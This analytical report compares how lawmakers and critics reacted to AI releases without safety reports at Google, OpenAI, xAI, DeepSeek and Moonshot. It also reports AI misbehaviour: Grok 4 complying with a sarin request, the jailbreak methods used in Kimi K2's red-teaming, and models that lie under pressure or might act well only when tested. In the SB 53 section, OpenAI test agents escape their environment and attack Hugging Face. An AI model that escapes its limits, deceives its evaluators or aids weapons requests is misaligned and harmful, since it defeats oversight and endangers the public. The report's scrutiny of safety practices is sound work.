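# Do critics and governments hold Western and Chinese AI labs to the same safety standard?

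## What counts as a safety lapse, and what a single standard would require

Since 2023, the leading American AI companies have usually published a safety report with each major model, and several have promised governments that they would. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 in July 2025. Chinese developers have released many models with no safety report. Researchers, journalists, regulators and government buyers may respond unevenly to such releases. Critics might scold Google for an omission they overlook in a Chinese company, or a government might ban a Chinese model for a fault it tolerates in an American one.

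A safety lapse is a release or incident in which a developer breaks a promise or rule, or departs from a common practice, meant to limit harm from its models. A Western lab is an AI developer based in the United States, the United Kingdom or Europe.

### System cards

A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing what the model can do, where it fails and which safety tests the developer ran. These usually include dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They also include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. One common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training.

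Outsiders depend on these reports to learn which dangers a developer looked for before release, what it found, and what it fixed. They can question the finished model, and if it is open-weight (anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter it) they can test it closely, but they can't learn these things that way. The newsletter Transformer raised this problem about Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build bioweapons, and Google's model was by many accounts better than theirs. Without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it carried the same risk.

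A developer may have tested a model even if it has not published a card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), Nolan and Kahn write that a Google spokesperson told them the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A published card is not conclusive either, since it is the company's own account and may be thin or late. Nolan and Kahn note that critics had faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 as too short and lacking in detail, and that OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the launch.

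### Promises and rules

The first promise to publish such reports came at the White House in July 2023. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the companies that made it as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report would cover the model's safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where it was responsible to publish them), its significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

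The July text, which appears in full in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, covers only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which then meant systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company trailing the leaders would therefore have to publish a report under the September wording but not the July wording. Neither version sets a deadline for the report, so a company that publishes weeks late can argue that it kept its word. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed.

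Western and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are not on the list.

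The signatories' most definite promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks for thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and commits companies not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. The wording on individual models is looser. Signatories affirmed "current best practices", which include publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised to be publicly transparent about their risk assessments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted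 parties such as their home government, which would be the US government for Google and the Chinese government for Zhipu.

The Seoul text does not clearly require signatories to publish a system card on release day. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory some months behind the leaders could argue that its latest model is not covered.

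The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies, including xAI, had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, put Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had published nothing, along with France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All three Chinese signatories had therefore missed the deadline, but anyone who criticises Zhipu for this could make the same criticism of Mistral.

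DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the international ones.

The European Union's main instrument is a law, the AI Act. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The European Commission released a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but Euronews (2025) pointed out that it must still obey the Act. TechInformed noted that the first list contained no Chinese company, and none of the large Chinese labs had joined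 by September 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code also puts less weight on publication than the White House promises did. Signatories must send their full safety report on a model to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

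The voluntary undertakings of the companies that matter most for a comparison are as follows.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024–25 | Safety framework published by December 2025 | EU Code, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Yes | Refused |
| xAI | No | Signed | Yes | One chapter |
| Mistral | No | Signed | No | Signed |
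| Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI | No | Signed | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

California later made reports compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy such a model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the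 requirement.

These larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A large American lab that released a model without a card in March 2025 was at most breaking a promise, but since January 2026 it would be breaking state law. But only the state's attorney general can sue, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

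SB 53's definitions apply regardless of a developer's nationality, but the computing threshold has in practice divided labs by country. When the law passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, observed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. Chinese labs have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks too. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

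New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. The Illinois law goes further by requiring outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The study also found that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any American state law. The EU's computing threshold is lower, and the Commission can designate smaller models individually, so European law could cover a Chinese model that SB 53 misses.

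China's main check comes before a service launches. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, oversees the process and publishes the names of registered services. Political content weighs heavily in the process. Companies do not have to publish a safety report, and the measures do not cover a model that its developer never offers to the public in mainland China.

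A Chinese lab can therefore obey its home law without giving foreign readers anything to read. It also faces an official hurdle that its American rivals do not face at home. The White House's June 2026 executive order set up government access to models before release, but only for companies that volunteer, as CSIS notes.

### Four yardsticks

Critics of a release often run together four complaints that call for different evidence.

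Judging developers only by whether they keep their promises favors those that promise least. Nolan and Kahn judged Google's silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro against the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct from October 2023. A critic applying the same test to Grok 4 would have to leave out the White House commitments, because xAI never signed them. For DeepSeek's models, the critic would have to leave out both the White House and Seoul commitments.

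Critics can fault a developer for missing disclosure even if it never promised to disclose anything. They compare what the developer published with what its peers publish for models of similar ability, and they can do this for a company in Hangzhou as well as for one in California. Transformer called Google's broken commitment bad in itself, but thought it a bigger problem that people could not know how much risk they were taking on.

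Unsafe behaviour is a property of the model, so testers can measure it regardless of what the developer has published. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The length of a developer's system card doesn't affect such results, so a model with no card might still do well on the same tests.

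The most serious complaint is about actual harm to people or property, which the rules often cover poorly. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents, mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic damage. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hacking incident involving OpenAI fell outside the law. A developer can therefore have no legal duty to report a serious incident, yet can break the law by being late with a document about a harmless model.

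### Testing for a double standard

A double standard means treating similar lapses differently when no relevant difference justifies it. One can test for this by comparing the reactions to two lapses that are similar by the same measure, then checking whether a relevant difference explains any gap. A difference is relevant if it bears on the complaint: what each developer had promised, how capable the models were, how many people used them, or whether the developer could still withdraw or repair its model. Nationality alone is not a relevant difference, although facts that often go with it may be.

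Suppose Alder, a company in Boston, and Banyan, a company in Hangzhou, release equally capable chatbots in the same month. Both signed the Seoul commitments, and neither publishes a system card. Within a week newspapers criticise Alder and forty legislators write to its chief executive, while nobody mentions Banyan. If Alder has 200 million users and Banyan one million, the difference in reach justifies some of the extra scrutiny of Alder. If Banyan's model is open-weight, that is a reason to scrutinise Banyan more, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas Alder can still fix or withdraw its chatbot. If the two companies match in both respects and differ only in where they are based, the critics and legislators have applied a double standard.

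If Banyan never signed anything, critics can fairly accuse only Alder of breaking its word. But they have no reason to treat Banyan's missing card as a smaller gap in public knowledge, since the same information is missing. Even for one pair of releases, whether the labs deserve equal criticism can depend on whether critics are judging broken promises or missing information.

Reactions also need to be compared on both strength and speed. A social media post is a weak reaction, an open letter is stronger, a formal investigation is stronger still, and a ban can end a product's use. Speed is the time from the release or incident to the reaction. Transformer criticised Google within days of Gemini 2.5 Pro's launch, and Nolan and Kahn's article appeared about two weeks after the launch, but neither could force Google to do anything. A ban six months after a release is much slower but also much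 stronger. Regulators are slower partly because they need a legal power and evidence that will survive a challenge, whereas a journalist can publish the same afternoon. A fair comparison therefore sets journalists' treatment of one lab beside journalists' treatment of another, and does the same for regulators.

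## Missing safety reports at Google, OpenAI and xAI

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google each released a major new AI product to the public before publishing its system card, and OpenAI decided not to write one for a third product, GPT-4.1. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July. The main cases up to mid-2026 also include a release that came with a card but led to a dispute over state law.

| Release | Date | System card | Who objected |
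|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | Some weeks later | Press |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six pages on 16 April, longer report in late June | Researchers, press, 60 UK lawmakers |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | Press |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Researchers at rival labs, press |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day | Watchdog groups |
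| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | A newsletter |

Google drew a stronger reaction than xAI despite a shorter delay. Sixty lawmakers wrote to Google about a model card that came 22 days after the model's release, while xAI took 42 days to publish one for Grok 4. But Google had promised more than xAI, and its model was arguably the best in the world when it came out.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

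Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025, labelled "Experimental". PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, reports in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing model card to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April, saying the company considered the model an experimental release. But anyone could use the model, and Google was already advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

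The reporters Nolan and Kahn also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had evaluated earlier Gemini models, or to its American counterpart, but got no answer. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them that if companies kept falling short of their voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to require transparency. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards.

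Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. By then it was calling the model a "Preview", though PauseAI describes this version and the earlier one as essentially the same. It is unclear how much the press influenced the publication. Google told Fortune on 2 April, a week before the magazine ran its article, that a report was coming, but it was answering Fortune's questions.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Bankston calling the new card "meager". The card lacked details of red-teaming, such as attempts to get the model to give instructions for a biological weapon. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished and decided to hold back the results until all its users had access. The first possibility would be much more serious,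 but outsiders could not tell which was true.

A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Bankston worried that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity would then have no published results of their own, although fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. Dataconomy (2025) quoted two other policy specialists. Peter Wildeford said that the report was so thin and weeks late that it was impossible to verify Google's safety commitments. Thomas Woodside noted that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

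On 28 April Google updated the card to mention external testers but did not name them. It published a longer report in late June. PauseAI found that none of the documents published by then identified the testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

PauseAI's British members then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK lawmakers from several parties. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, which would rule out the "experimental" defence. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, and for the names of all government agencies and outside testers, with the dates of their tests. British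 lawmakers had particular reasons to write to DeepMind, since it has its headquarters in London and the UK had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

PauseAI based its case on two of the Seoul commitments. Under the first, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations where appropriate. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the Seoul text sets no date for publishing the results, so PauseAI alleged only a breach of the spirit of this commitment. Its stronger charge concerned the eighth, under which companies explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment. PauseAI called Google's silence on this an explicit breach. Google could have replied that this commitment has no deadline either, but by August it had left a direct question unanswered for almost five months.

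Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI was among the testers of Gemini 2.5. A spokesperson told Time magazine that the institute had received the model only after the public release, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers. The lawmakers had thus obtained information that reporters had been requesting since April. The timing was awkward for Google, because a government tester cannot warn anyone before a release if it receives the model afterward. In its statement to Fortune, the company did not agree to any of the three demands.

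Google has published more since. In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it released Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google now publishes model cards for its smaller models too. Dataconomy noted in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash had no report, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) came out in May 2026. The lawmakers may have contributed to this change, but by then Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice and faced a new law in California.

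### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI published its safety report for deep research late. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The same week, it released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

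Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

OpenAI had a strong case that releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report kept to its White House promise, since the model trailed even OpenAI's own best models. That case is weaker if the complaint is about missing information, because a model may be able to help someone make a weapon without being the best on the market.

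The argument would also excuse many Chinese releases, so critics who accept it from OpenAI need a reason to reject it from a Chinese lab. One possible reason is that OpenAI had published safety results for stronger models of its own, so readers could roughly guess that a weaker one was no more dangerous. They can't make that comparison for a lab that has published nothing about any of its models. Even for OpenAI the guess is shaky, because two models can differ in their safeguards as well as in their abilities.

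Kahn and Nolan also reported that OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that same week and stopped listing persuasion among the risks it assesses before release. OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being open about its policy, but others were alarmed. If OpenAI's caution depends partly on what competitors do, a careless release by any of them, in California or China, could make OpenAI less careful too.

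OpenAI drew much less criticism over GPT-4.1 than Google had over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, Nolan mentioned OpenAI's decision and Meta's sparse model card for Llama 4 as comparable cases, but the lawmakers had written only to Google.

### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card, in the same week that Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and shortly after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The best-known objections came from employees of competing labs. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. He complained that xAI had released no information about safety testing, and that the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.

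Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as labs that publish model cards. He added that DeepSeek's R1 model was easy to jailbreak but at least sometimes needed a jailbreak. Barak, a researcher at an American lab, therefore judged another American lab to be worse than a Chinese one. He was being generous to DeepSeek, since a developer can publish a model card without any dangerous-capability tests.

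Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least assessed their models before release and documented the results. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for extra safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He also pointed out that Grok 4 had been looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and that xAI had not documented this behavior.

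Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether it had a card or would publish one. In April, Google had also said that it had done its tests, but unlike xAI, it had promised a report.

Barak and Marks worked for companies that compete with xAI, and Hendrycks had a role at xAI. These ties do little to weaken the basic complaint, because anyone could check that xAI had published no card. Rivalry is more likely to affect which lapses people discuss. Marks did mention the failings of Google and OpenAI, but he worked for neither.

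xAI published its first model card, covering Grok 4, on 20 August, along with a safety framework that it called a Risk Management Framework. The card showed why the six-week gap mattered. xAI judged that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so it was relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, examined both documents in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He wrote that Grok 4 had come out in July with no meaningful guardrails, and that even after the card appeared it complied with a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. It later began to refuse.

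xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries. Stein-Perlman could not reconcile this with what he had seen, and suspected that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they stated the harmful purpose openly. If he is right, the public had access for more than a month to a model whose maker thought it needed safeguards, while the safeguards did not work. He did not regard this as a catastrophe. In his view, misuse through a company's own service is a fairly small risk at present, partly because people can turn to other models with weak safeguards.

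He was harsher about the framework. xAI defined the risk it would accept of losing control over a model as a score on a test called MASK. Testers ask a question in a way that pressures the model to answer falsely, then ask it again neutrally. If the two answers differ, they count the first as a lie. In one example of the pressure, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI committed to deploying a model only if it lied less than half the time.

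Stein-Perlman argued that MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model with secret goals might behave well whenever it suspected a test. He also thought the limit far too lax. A model can avoid lying by evading the question, so it could pass while rarely telling the truth. xAI's earlier Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. He added that xAI had dropped the numerical thresholds for dangerous-capability tests that appeared in an earlier draft of the framework.

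Within two days of publishing the card, xAI deleted every mention of UK AISI from it without announcing the change. The original card had reported the institute's finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. The institute had also found that the model was less capable at hacking than a human professional. xAI kept the hacking claim but attributed it only to third-party testing. Stein-Perlman said he did not know why.

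xAI published the documents after the criticism, and perhaps because of it, but it also had other reasons. It had promised in its draft to update the framework within three months, and had taken six. The EU's rules had also just begun to apply. The new policy constrained xAI only loosely. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported in the autumn that xAI had soon violated the policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a violation that AI Lab Watch had spotted.

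### The first dispute under California's law

On the day xAI launched Grok 4, California state senator Scott Wiener announced that he was turning his AI bill, SB 53, into a transparency requirement for the largest developers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the idea to a working group that Governor Newsom had convened, so Grok 4 did not prompt it. But the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were public by the time Newsom signed the bill in September.

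The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published its system card the same day. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group concluded that OpenAI had broken the law.

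OpenAI disputed this, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company said it meant the safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and was using proxies.

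Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rules before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) does not help the company's argument, because it advertises the model's capacity for "long-running tasks". That is not necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish the two.

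SB 53 lets each company write the safety framework it must then follow. A company with a vague framework can therefore defend itself more easily, and one that promised very little would be hard to find in violation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over a different incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance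 laws. SB 53 did not cover the incident, a gap that Wiener called a mistake, according to Pho. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns disclosure. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

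Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI complained California was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. But the state is suing over an attack on another company that lasted about two and a half days, and over assurances that it considers misleading. To show a double standard, OpenAI would need to point to a comparable attack by a rival's agents that California has not acted on.

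### Cards in 2026

The large American labs now routinely publish cards. OpenAI's list of them, *Deployment safety*, includes additions to earlier cards for modest updates to its GPT-6 models, so OpenAI now documents releases much smaller than GPT-4.1. Google's delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in private testing in the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder, so no card was due yet.

xAI's record also improved for a while. It published xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November 2025. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, it updated its safety framework and declared in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it complied with the law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed in April, with tests for weapons-related abilities, hacking and manipulation. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI now states that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier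 models.

xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, was late again with the model card for Grok 4.5. It launched the model on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Two days later, a reviewer in Handy AI's *Model Drop* advised against using Grok 4.5 for any regulated work that required a model card, because it didn't have one. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July.

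Six days is a short delay by the standards of 2025, and in March of that year it would have been a minor embarrassment for Google. But SB 53 now requires companies to publish the report by the day of deployment. SpaceXAI therefore broke the law if Grok 4.5 exceeds the law's computing threshold and the company had not published the required information in some other form. Its delay still attracted far less attention than those of 2025.

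The Grok 4.5 model card contained significant safety results. With the model's usual safeguards off, SpaceXAI tested it on CyberGym, which requires a model to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, against 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the safeguards on, according to the company, the model complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under jailbreak attacks. SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and the coding results come first. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from later that summer, runs to about 40 pages, compared with 22 for Grok 4.5. Even so, xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

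### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, a group of academics and technologists issued *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They objected to the company's conduct rather than its system cards. They wrote that Anthropic warns of the dangers of AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first, and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The organisers pointed to its February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

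The signatories otherwise disagree about much of AI policy. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, an advocate of faster AI development who is better known online as Beff Jezos.

Some critics acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because they think no other company presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a reasonable complaint about its advertising, particularly when investors are about to rely on it. But it is a poor guide to which lab is most dangerous, because Anthropic is being criticized for weakening pledges that some of its American and Chinese competitors never made.

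Competitors also took part in this criticism. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, River AI. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories. Its director, Hendrycks, had defended xAI's testing of Grok 4 sixteen months earlier, when a researcher at Anthropic was one of the main critics.

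## How Chinese releases without safety reports were received

Two days after xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that had no safety report either. The press and researchers at rival labs condemned xAI. Two well-known newsletters praised K2's abilities and price without asking how Moonshot had tested it. A year later, one of them complained at length about the lack of safeguards in K2's successor, Kimi K3.

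### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, which caused American technology shares to fall and started a long argument about whether China had caught up. That June, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and often criticises labs over safety, gave ten reasons for the excitement, including a free app that showed the model's reasoning and a misleading story that the model had cost six million dollars. He reprinted the passage a year later in *On Kimi K3*.

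Only one of the ten concerned safety. Mowshowitz wrote that DeepSeek had released R1 irrevocably as soon as it was at all viable, with an attitude he summed up as "what even is safety testing". He said this made the company look closer to the American labs than it was. A lab that skips weeks of testing releases its model weeks sooner, so anyone who measures the gap between the two countries by release dates will underestimate it.

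Critics could have held DeepSeek to the domestic commitments it signed in December 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, these included red-teaming for severe threats and transparency about the abilities and limits of frontier models. DeepSeek released R1 the next month and added safety material to the R1 paper when Nature published it in September 2025, about eight months after the release, a far longer delay than Google's or xAI's. Barak cited DeepSeek as an example of a lab that publishes model cards in July, two months before the Nature paper appeared.

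A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested R1 within a week of its release. The government then kept the results internal for months while the department's leaders failed to reach a decision. Officials can therefore stay publicly silent about a model that worries them.

### Kimi K2 and Grok 4

Moonshot released K2 on 11 July 2025 with its weights, code and a blog post, and published a technical report later that month. The February 2026 revision of the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) ends its evaluation section with what the team calls a comprehensive safety evaluation. The team used Promptfoo, an open-source tool, to generate hostile prompts on topics from hate speech to chemical and biological weapons, and had people review the results.

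Some prompts requested harmful material plainly, while others disguised the request. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions meant to override the model's own. An iterative jailbreak repeatedly rewrites a request until the model complies. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and works up to the harmful one. The models passed the following percentages of tests on criminal topics, including weapons and cybercrime.

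| Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Prompt injection | 75.8 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 98.5 |
| Iterative jailbreak | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Crescendo | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

K2 passed every plain test but failed more than four in ten tests under each of the last two attacks. It still withstood iterative jailbreaks better than the other three models. But the samples were small. The team generated three prompts for each combination of topic and attack, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese, so K2's result on chemical and biological weapons under any one jailbreak depends on a handful of questions.

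The team also chose an easy comparison for safety. It measured K2's coding, mathematics and general knowledge against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its safety only against three Chinese open-weight models. It tested whether K2 would answer harmful requests, but not how much its answers would help someone build a weapon. The second test matters more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the training that makes it refuse.

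Moonshot disclosed some safety testing, but no dangerous-capability evaluations of the kind American labs publish. Reviewers writing in the first days after the release had only the blog post and the model.

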